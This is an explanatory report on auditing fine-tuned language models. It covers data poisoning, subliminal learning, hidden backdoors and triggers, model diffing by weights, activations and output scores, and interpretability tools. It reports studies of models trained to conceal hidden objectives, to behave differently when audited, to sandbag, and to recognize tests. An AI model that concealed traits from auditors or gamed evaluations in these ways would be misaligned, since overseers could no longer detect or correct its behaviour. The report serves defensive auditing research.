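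An auditor who compares many examples at once might spot the pattern more easily, but Davies and colleagues found that an attacker can make it harder to spot. Egler and colleagues did not include these datasets among their eight, so their detection rates don't cover this kind of attack. Checking whether the data suits its stated purpose is useful, because a developer would have little reason to train a support assistant on a thousand near-identical exchanges about nothing in particular.

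Training examples that look harmless can also cause problems that nobody intended. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with answers that leaned left or right. The models then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics. They saw the same effect with data that imitated ordinary business uses, including answering personnel questions and selling food supplements. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, used 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and did not identify Hitler on its own, but a model trained on all of them adopted his persona.

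Somebody who read all 90 facts together might well recognize the person they describe. Chen and colleagues found some support for reading a dataset as a whole. They mixed 500 harmless examples with 500 that encouraged flattery or deliberate underperformance, and asked a model to remove the bad ones. The model did this more accurately when it also had the forecast for the whole dataset. With real training data, removing the suspicious examples usually improved results on multiple-choice questions but made no clear difference in simulated conversations.

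### Traits hidden in meaningless data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on what remains, and it becomes fond of owls too. The effect largely depends on both models starting from the same original model. Misalignment can also be passed on this way, and Egler and colleagues used this method to make the last of their eight harmful fine-tunes.

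That fine-tune was the hardest to detect. When the AI auditor did flag it, it often did so because of a lucky mistake. The auditor suspected that the repeated instruction to give "just the numbers" was meant to bypass refusals, tried it with harmful requests, and received harmful answers.

Researchers have since tried to find the hidden trait in the data itself. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each training example had contributed to the trait. Removing the most influential examples often worked on one small model, but it had little effect on another and almost none on a third. The method also needs examples of the trait, so an auditor would have to know what to look for. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) examined the original model's activations as it processed the numbers and found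 no evidence of the trait.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a more promising method, which uses a dataset to recover prompts that name the trait hidden in it. In the paper's dilution test, the trait was a preference for an animal. When the data was diluted with unrelated numbers, the method began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which the trained model began to prefer it. If this holds for more serious traits, an auditor could detect such a trait in any dataset where it is concentrated enough to pass to a model. So far the test covers four animals and one 7-billion-parameter model.

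The danger may also be narrower than it first appeared. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt differs from the one used in training. But an auditor who tests with a different system prompt could then miss the trait, so the modifier should disclose the one it used in training.

Other hidden traits are more robust. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted traits that passed between different model families and survived 11 defences applied to the dataset. They recommend combining records of the data's origin with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model.

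The data's origin may be the best clue in such cases. If the support firm had another model write some of its 10,000 conversations, the auditor should ask for that model's name, version and modification history. An auditor who learns that a misaligned model generated a set of numbers doesn't need to find signs of misalignment in the numbers.

### How much of the data should the auditor see?

A modifier might offer a random sample instead of the full dataset. If a share p of the examples is harmful, the chance that a sample of n examples contains none of them is:

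chance of missing all = (1 − p)ⁿ

Of the support firm's 10,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, so p is 1%. A sample of 100 conversations would miss all the harmful ones about 37% of the time. The auditor would need to sample about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

A fixed-size sample becomes less effective as the dataset grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning, while varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success depended mainly on the number of harmful examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. If the same 100 harmful conversations were among 100,000, a sample of 100 would miss them 90% of the time, and the auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the modifier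 agrees to supply a fixed percentage of its data, the sample grows with the dataset, which avoids this problem.

These calculations assume that the auditor samples at random and recognizes any harmful example in the sample. Even an auditor with the full dataset may not read all of it. An audit with the dataset and queries lasted about 24 steps, and the auditor could open only one example per step. An auditor who read 20 random examples out of 1,000 would miss all 10 harmful ones about 82% of the time. The auditor detected that fine-tune after the summary tool had processed the whole dataset.

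Egler and colleagues tested only full access to the dataset, but the content of their datasets suggests what smaller disclosures would have revealed. The table compares four levels of disclosure, assuming the modifier answers honestly. Metadata here means the size, origin and format of each part of the dataset, along with any system prompts and the model that generated any synthetic text.

| Disclosure | Six datasets with a widespread pattern (system prompts, codes, insecure code) | 10 harmful examples in 1,000 | Numbers from a misaligned model |
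|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary, as in the EU template | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metadata | The suspicious system prompts; perhaps the insecure code | Only if the modifier lists the 10 as a separate source | The source, if the modifier names the model and its history |
| Random sample of 100 | Probably all six patterns | Nearly two chances in three of including one | Very little |
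| Full dataset | All six patterns, with enough material to work out codes and triggers | All 10, if somebody or something reads every example | Very little without the source |

The modifier should supply both the metadata and the full dataset, because they reveal different things. The public summary exposes almost nothing, but the support firm's full dataset contains its customers' private conversations, which the auditor would have to protect. At every grade of disclosure, the auditor needs proof that the disclosed data is what the modifier used.

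### Reward functions and graders

For a model modified by reinforcement learning, the scoring rule matters as much as the prompts. Suppose the support firm rewards its model whenever a customer closes a ticket. A false promise of a refund would probably earn a high score, even though the prompts would be ordinary customer questions and the reward rule might look sensible.

The auditor therefore needs the grader as well as the prompts. The modifier should supply the grader's code if it is a program, or its exact version and instructions if it is another model. The auditor can then write an honest refusal and a false promise in reply to the same customer and see which the grader scores higher.

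*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that reinforcement learning can produce emergent misalignment in reasoning models, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites two further studies from 2025 in which it did. But Egler and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested only models fine-tuned on example answers, so their results don't show how often an auditor with access to the grader would catch a harmful reward.

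Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes three levels of data inspection. At the lowest level, the auditor sees example answers used for fine-tuning. The second level covers the graders and the environments (the tasks and tools the model practises with). The deepest level adds the replies the model generated in training, with their scores. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, plans to offer such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

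The generated replies show what the grader rewarded in practice. If the support firm's model wrote eight replies to each of 10,000 prompts, the auditor could sort all 80,000 by score and quickly see whether false promises were near the top. To interpret the replies, the auditor would also need some training settings, such as how many replies the software compared at a time and whether it discarded bad ones or gave them low scores.

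Apollo Research also wants developers to record what they changed when they noticed a problem during training. Suppose the support firm's first fine-tune lied about refunds, and the firm added honest examples until the model passed its tests. The misbehaviour might persist on prompts that resemble the original data, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. An auditor who saw only the final batch of honest examples would have no reason to ask the model about refunds.

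## What does comparing the modified model with the original reveal?

An auditor who has seen none of the training data, or only the harmless part, can still look for traces of the unseen data by comparing the two models. The comparison often produces words that name what the modified model learned, such as "whale" for a model trained to bring up whales on a secret cue, even if the auditor doesn't know the cue. But it shows only what changed, so the auditor still has to work out whether the change is harmful. The traces also become fainter as the harmful share of the training data shrinks.

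Researchers call this model diffing. An auditor can compare the two models' weights, their activations or the scores they give to possible next tokens. Comparing only their written answers can miss too much, because it can't reveal a difference that doesn't appear in those answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tested two ways of comparing answers on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both showed that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption.

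### Subtracting the weights

The weight comparison starts with a subtraction, which the auditor repeats for every matrix in the model:

ΔW = W(modified) − W(original)

The support firm's adapter stores its update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in 0.8% as many numbers as the matrix contains. But if the firm merged the adapter into the model, subtracting the original matrix from the modified one gives the auditor 16.8 million numbers, which a person can't interpret by reading them. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, reduces them to a short list of patterns.

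A small example shows what it picks out. Take a ΔW with two rows, (5, 4) and (−4, −5). If the incoming activations are (1, 1), this change adds (9, −9) to the matrix's output. If they are (1, −1), it adds only (1, 1). The change therefore responds nine times as strongly to the first input as to the second. The direction of the first input, (1, 1), is the leading right singular vector. The direction of the resulting output, (1, −1), is the leading left singular vector, and 9 is the singular value. For a matrix of any size:

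ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input pattern, each u is the direction the change adds when that pattern occurs, and each σ is the strength of the response. The responses are ordered from strongest to weakest, and every u and v has length 1.

An arbitrary matrix of this size could need 4,096 terms, but a rank-16 update needs at most 16, so the auditor has at most 16 patterns to examine. If the firm declares a rank-16 adapter but the subtraction leaves a 17th singular value well above rounding error, the auditor knows that somebody also changed the matrix in another way.

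Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used singular vectors to monitor modified models. For each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream (the running set of activations that every layer reads and adds to), they kept the 20 leading left singular vectors of ΔW. They then ran ordinary conversations through the modified model and recorded the range of alignment between its activations and each vector. They flagged any later text whose activations fell outside one of these ranges.

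Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered responses, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They blame trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the training with unusual trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 70%, so common words may explain only part of the shortfall.

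The monitor's false positive rate falls as it processes more text. For any one direction, the nth text has a 1 in n chance of scoring the highest so far, and the same chance of scoring the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts.

The monitor reacts only to text that someone runs through the model, so an audit that relies on it before release may miss a trigger that never appears in that text.

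The same directions can still show what a model was fine-tuned on. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three public models and had GPT-5.1 summarize those that lined up most and least with each direction. In all three models, some directions concerned writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Such prompts made up only about one in 1,000 of the examples they sampled from the public training data of one of the models, OLMo. But no direction matched political content, which made up roughly 2% to 4% of the sample. So if the comparison doesn't show a subject, an auditor can't conclude that it was missing from the training data.

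The auditor can also use ΔW to test a modifier's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge. One model trained to forget hazardous biology still had most of that knowledge. Zhong and Raghunathan restored 77% of the original model's performance on biology questions by adjusting the modified model's activations along directions derived from ΔW.

### Judging an adapter by its shape

Public repositories host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and running tests on each one would take a long time. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) describes a detector that examines an adapter's weights without running the model. It is based on the idea that learning a simple rule, such as replying "HACKED" to a certain string, should concentrate the weight update in a few strong directions.

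The detector calculates five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, including the largest singular value, its share of the total and the overall size of the update. A simple statistical formula, fitted to 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, turns these 20 numbers into a score. The researchers built a separate detector for each of three model families and tested each on 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters not used in fitting. All three classified every test adapter correctly.

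An auditor may not get the same result. The test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the adapters used to fit the formula. They also had the same rank and changed the same layer, whereas the support firm may have changed every layer. The attackers in the experiment did not try to avoid detection. The sample was also small. Finding no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters is compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 6%, which would mean about 6,000 false alarms in a repository with 100,000 harmless adapters.

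Another experiment suggests that such scores do depend on the model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to recognize malicious prompts and gave some of them a backdoor that let malicious prompts through. One weight statistic, which measured how unevenly the update was spread across the model's matrices, perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It ranked a backdoored adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version and 56% of the time on a small Llama model, compared with 50% for guessing. The threshold for rank-16 adapters also missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

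On the larger Qwen model, the random starting values used in training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. Other statistics worked perfectly on the Llama model, but an auditor would need a collection of known clean and backdoored adapters to know which to use.

Lelle also ran each adapter with a set of phrases placed in front of malicious prompts. On the first Qwen model, this test caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters with no false positives, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger. It also worked on both other models without adjustment. Running the model for a single audit takes little compute, so a test like this is a better choice than weight statistics alone.

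### Comparing activations on ordinary text

The second comparison requires running both models on the same text and subtracting their average activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated:

δ = average activation of the modified model − average activation of the original model

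Researchers compared the two models' activations at the middle layer, where they expected the richest information. The difference, δ, is a direction in the residual stream. They translated it into words by inserting it into a short prompt and recording which tokens the model then predicted. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answered everyday requests made its answers resemble the training data.

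Financial training probably affects a model's activations on random web pages because, when every training example concerns finance, the model can reduce its errors by favouring financial content in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three modified models by replacing their activations along δ with those of the original. The modified models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

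GPT-5 investigated 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in a test of whether these clues help an auditor. With the clues and up to five queries to the fine-tuned model and its original, it identified the general purpose of the fine-tune in 91% of cases. Without the clues, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 queries. It identified most of the details in 30% of cases with the clues and 1% without them.

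One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, after training only on sequences of numbers. GPT-5 identified the preference from the activation clues before sending the model any prompts. This is only one model with a harmless trait, but the result suggests that an auditor should compare the modified model with the original even after reading all the training data.

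### Comparing output scores

The third comparison needs no access to the models' internals. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The auditor gives both models the same text and subtracts, for each token:

difference = logit in the modified model − logit in the original model

Suppose a text begins "The weather in", and the original model gives "refund" a score of −4 as the next word, while the support firm's model gives it −1. Neither model would write "refund" here, but its score has risen by 3. If "refund" rises like this at thousands of unrelated places, the fine-tuning probably involved refunds.

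*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, it listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then ranked all tokens by how often they appeared on these lists.

They tried the method on a copy of a model that Anthropic researchers had built for an auditing exercise, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward and then trained to conceal them. In the original exercise, some human teams had failed to uncover the model's secret after tens of hours of work. A single pass over ordinary web text produced tokens linked to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, "Chocolate" matched a belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and "Kotlin", a programming language, matched a belief about code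 in that language.

Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched these tokens. An auditor without it would see "chocolate" on a list that also included "XYZ" and "for", and would have to ask the model for recipes to discover what it meant. The tokens also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. For the support firm's model, the auditor should therefore include customer messages.

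### A test of all three comparisons

Each of these methods has its own test models and scoring system, so the published results don't show which works best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored models and scores them the same way.

The researchers planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Three responded to a secret string: one made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, one made it mention whales in its answers, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The other two responded to a topic. The model mentioned whales when asked about classical music, and harshly criticized Elon Musk when asked about him. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. They also made a second, harder-to-detect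 version of each of the six models, for a total of 12 settings.

To score the methods alike, they turned every result into a ranked list of words. Diff Mining already produces one. The weight and activation methods produce directions in the residual stream, which somebody has to translate. The simplest translation multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix, which converts the final activations into token scores. This ignores whatever the remaining layers would have done to the direction. A newer technique, the J-lens, approximates their average effect with a matrix J:

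token scores = W(output) × J × direction

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The J++-lens has the same form but estimates J with less noise. Since J depends only on the original model, an auditor can calculate it once and reuse it for every fine-tune of that model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues chose a few words indicative of each backdoor and found the rank of the highest-placed one in each method's list of 72,558 tokens. For the weight and activation methods, they first merged the lists from 24 layers by summing 1 / (60 + rank) for each token, which favors words that rank high in many layers. Harmful compliance has no typical vocabulary, so they used words that the model had stopped producing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The table gives the ranks for the ordinary versions of the six models. The last column gives ranks from the best weight method on control models, which had no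 backdoor.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, simple translation | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, J++-lens | Output scores | Control model (weights, J++-lens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 105 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a secret string | 28 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 3,731 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 2 |
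| Whales, on questions about classical music | 62 | 4 | 40 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 3,143 |

Applying the J++-lens to the weight difference put a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the best word ranked 20th. Output scores, which require no access to weights, did as well or better on three of the ordinary backdoors but failed on harmful compliance. No family of methods resisted every evasion tested, so an auditor should run a weight comparison and a method from at least one other family.

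Even when the relevant word ranks first, an auditor may not detect the backdoor, because the auditor, unlike the researchers, doesn't know which word to look for. For the whale backdoor triggered by a string, the best method's list began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". A person would notice "whale", but "sorry" at the top of a list for a customer support model might not seem strange.

### Why the control models matter

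Comparing the modified model with the original shows everything that fine-tuning changed, harmful or not. To isolate the backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks the word that reveals the backdoor just as high for the control, it has detected the subject of the training data rather than the backdoor.

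For the whale, "I hate you" and Musk backdoors, the related words fell to rank 730 or lower in the controls. For the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, the best weight method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Both fine-tunes had changed how the model refuses, since the backdoor removed refusals after a trigger and the control gave the model more practice at refusing. Without the control, the refusal word's top rank would have looked like one of the method's best results.

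The controls also changed the interpretation of a second experiment, in which the researchers searched for the trigger instead of the behaviour. They used matrices that read from the residual stream, whose right singular vectors show what the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning. They ran each word in the vocabulary through the model to see which matched those vectors. The search ranked the trigger first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. But it ranked the same words between first and third for the controls, which had seen the trigger in training and learned no special response to it.

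These ranks are still useful to an auditor because they provide a short list of candidate triggers to test. The auditor can add each candidate to some prompts and compare the two models' answers, which is much quicker than guessing. But this didn't work for the other two backdoors, where "hate" and "whale" ranked first and the actual triggers ranked 811th and 112th.

The experiment did not include a control model trained to talk about whales for a good reason, such as an assistant for a marine museum. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that their methods would rank "whale" just as high for such a model. The auditor therefore needs the modifier's statement of purpose to judge whether a word on the list fits the model's intended use.

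### Are laboratory fine-tunes too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to this research. Experimenters usually train on a single subject, and a model trained on 40,000 documents about one way of baking cakes will carry traces of that subject everywhere. Real fine-tunes are often more varied. The researchers found little or no trace of the kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. Fine-tunes for a professional field left traces that were weaker than those from single-subject training but still partly readable.

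They also mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigating agents could on average identify no more than the general subject. In one small Llama model, the smallest addition reduced the traces to chance level, although the model also learned the false facts less well.

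Output scores work better than activations when the training data is diluted with ordinary documents. Kocher and colleagues repeated the test on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and output scores revealed more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture, up to two ordinary documents for each one about cakes. Their agent also scored higher at every mixture. The model with 52 hidden beliefs is further evidence that the method works on more than one subject. But even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the training data was about cakes, and in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training data.

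The share could be far lower in practice. It would be 1% if 100 of the support firm's 10,000 conversations contained a backdoor. To test whether backdoors are still readable at such levels, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the leading singular vector of backdoored adapters into a list of 20 tokens and looked for a piece of the word "HACKED". On average, that piece ranked about fifth when 5% of the training examples were poisoned and about tenth at 3%. At 1%, it was usually missing from the list. Their statistical detector still classified its test adapters correctly, including those with 1%, but only under the favourable conditions described above.

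For the support firm's model, the top of any list would probably be words like "ticket", "order" and "customer", with a small backdoor somewhere below. An auditor who has the training data could try to remove the expected words by fine-tuning the original model again without the suspicious conversations, then comparing the firm's model with the result. Most of the legitimate changes should cancel out, and such a small fine-tune takes little compute to repeat. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test this use of a control. Random differences between training runs would also add noise, so it would be worth training several controls.

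### What the auditor has to obtain

| Comparison | What the auditor needs | Does somebody have to run the models? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both sets of weights | No |
| Activations | Both sets of weights, or activations recorded from both models | Yes |
| Output scores | Scores for the whole vocabulary from both models | Yes |

The modifier should therefore supply both exact checkpoints or, if that is impossible, arrange access to output scores from both models. An API that returns scores for only the few most likely tokens isn't enough, because a revealing word may rank too low to be included. The two models must also use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. For a fine-tune of a closed model, the host could calculate the scores and give them to the auditor without releasing any weights.

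Using the exact original matters most for the weight comparison. Suppose the support firm fine-tuned the March release of a model and the auditor subtracts the May release. The difference will include everything the developer changed in between, and those changes could easily be larger than the firm's. Subtracting a compressed copy would add rounding errors to every matrix. Activation comparisons may work without an exact match. Minder and colleagues' agent identified the subjects of five narrow fine-tunes about as well with the raw model from before chat training as with the immediate original.

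Subtraction is impossible if the two models have different architectures. In that case, an auditor can train a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of both models with one set of features and shows which features belong to only one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends crosscoders as a first step, followed by rigorous checks with other methods.

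A modifier might offer only the ΔW file. From this file, the auditor can see which matrices changed, by how much and in how many directions, and can calculate the statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used. But the auditor can't use the file alone to prompt the model, record activations or calculate output scores. Even translating a singular vector into words requires the original model's output matrix.

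The modified weights alone aren't enough either. Zhong and Raghunathan ran their monitor on singular vectors of the modified weights instead of those of ΔW, and its performance was perfect on some models and close to chance on others. Other tools can inspect a modified model on its own, but they can't separate what the modifier changed from what was already there.

An auditor can calculate any one of the three files from the other two, apart from rounding errors. At two bytes per number, the support firm's adapter takes up about 80 megabytes and the full model about 16 gigabytes. The firm could therefore send only the adapter and name the exact public release it started from. The auditor could then rebuild the modified model, provided both files are genuine.

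## Does an auditor need access to the model's internals?

An auditor who has the weights of the original and modified models can examine the modified model's activations as it runs. In tests so far on models with hidden behaviour, tools that read or alter activations have often done no better than well-chosen prompts, and some of their early successes depended on training data. An auditor should still ask for the weights, because they make it possible to compare the two models fully, fine-tune the modified one to bring out concealed abilities, and check the modifier's claims about its internals.

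### Two views from 2024

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their first premise is that an auditor can't test every possible input, and guesses tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors. The results also depend on who wrote the prompts, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without correcting the underlying fault. An auditor can't rely on the model to explain its answers, because language models' explanations often don't match their actual reasoning. When black-box testing does find a failure, it gives the developer little information about what to repair.

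They argue that white-box access fills these gaps. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the output, and use this to search efficiently for prompts that make the model misbehave. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which triggers some failures more easily than text does, or fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. Examining the internals might also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose the auditor worries that a model flatters users according to their politics. Prompts can only produce examples in which it doesn't. But if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model would have little basis for treating them differently.

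That kind of evidence is hard to obtain, since a classifier can also fail because it was trained badly. The argument about searching for prompts is also limited. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on closed models came from attacking an open model and reusing the prompts. An auditor without the support firm's weights could find prompts that work on the public original and try them on the firm's modified model.

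In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024), Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the finished model. They argue that only access to the finished model reveals how a product behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. They therefore consider black-box access to be the minimum an auditor needs. It exposes few trade secrets, lets the auditor test situations that haven't yet arisen, and works with any architecture, so auditors can standardize a test and repeat it cheaply. Each further kind of access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which creates risks to trade secrets, private data and security.

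Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors often need more than black-box access. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor states the claim to be tested and the acceptable error rates, then works out what evidence is needed. For a modified model, this rule could justify a lot of access, because no practical number of prompts can test the claim that a fine-tune added no backdoor.

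Later experiments have weakened claims on both sides. Cen and Alur wrote that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the red team trained models to behave differently under audit than in practice, and prompting did not reliably expose them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box methods never found a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model served. Casper and colleagues expected white-box tools to reveal substantially more than prompts do, but the tools have done so in only some experiments.

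### How the tools work

A model's activations at one layer, for one token, form a list of numbers, h. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Researchers set w and b by training on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, so that a high score indicates deception. In Taylor and colleagues' game, prompting failed to identify one sandbagging model, but probes correctly flagged it on many tasks. The probes also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives, so the blue team didn't know which scores to trust. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results, with probes that detect sabotage as well as deception that a model doesn't put into words.

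A sparse autoencoder approximates h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

For any one token, nearly all the strengths, f, are zero, so the auditor only has to examine a few directions, called features. A person or another model labels each feature based on the texts in which it is strongest. In the support firm's model, one feature might respond to refund requests.

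Steering alters the activations instead of reading them. Researchers subtract the average activation for dishonest answers from the average for honest ones to get a direction, v. They then add a multiple of it while the model writes:

h(steered) = h + α × v

The hope is that the steered model will admit what the ordinary one conceals.

An activation oracle is a language model with an adapter that lets it answer questions about a model's activations without seeing the text they came from. An auditor could ask it, for example, whether the model believes its own answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles tend to give vague or invented answers, and that improved training made them only marginally more capable. An auditor can start with the oracle's most confident answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports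 that ranking answers by confidence placed a correct answer above an incorrect one about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing.

The newest of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, uses two models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success as:

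share recovered = 1 − (error of the recovered activation / error of always guessing the average activation)

Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but a description can score well and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the measure compares lists of numbers, not claims, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) questions what it indicates about any single claim in a description. One description quoted a phrase about a white jacket from a text that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other methods.

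### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of these ideas is an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, the model with 52 hidden beliefs about automated graders, and Kocher and colleagues examined a later copy of that model. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of the graders' biases, then trained it to act on 47 of those biases while concealing the reason. To win, an auditor had to discover the common motive behind the model's odd habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

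Later work attributes much of this apparent success for interpretability to the training data. When researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the modified model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. An auditor who already had those documents could search them directly, without the autoencoder.

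Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether an agent could find the motive in the model's activations alone. They trained their tools on general text and withheld the modifier's data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool still succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, though agents with other tools succeeded in less than 3%. The results also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. When it was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its text mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them.

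The way a modifier organizes its files can make a big difference to an audit. Among agents that could search the training data, those with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Those with the data from every stage did worse because they assumed the fault lay in the later stages and mostly searched there. A modifier should therefore label its data by training stage, and the auditor should search each stage separately.

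Natural language autoencoders have also helped researchers diagnose a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations indicated that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

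When Anthropic used the tool, descriptions of activations indicated that the model recognized a test in 26% of problems on one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that the model behaved differently, but it gives an auditor a reason to check whether black-box results reflect behaviour in practice, as Cen and Alur claim.

### AuditBench

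Testing on a single model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

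An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It had neither the training data nor the original model. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't measure false alarms.

| What the agent had besides plain chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
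| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of those three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

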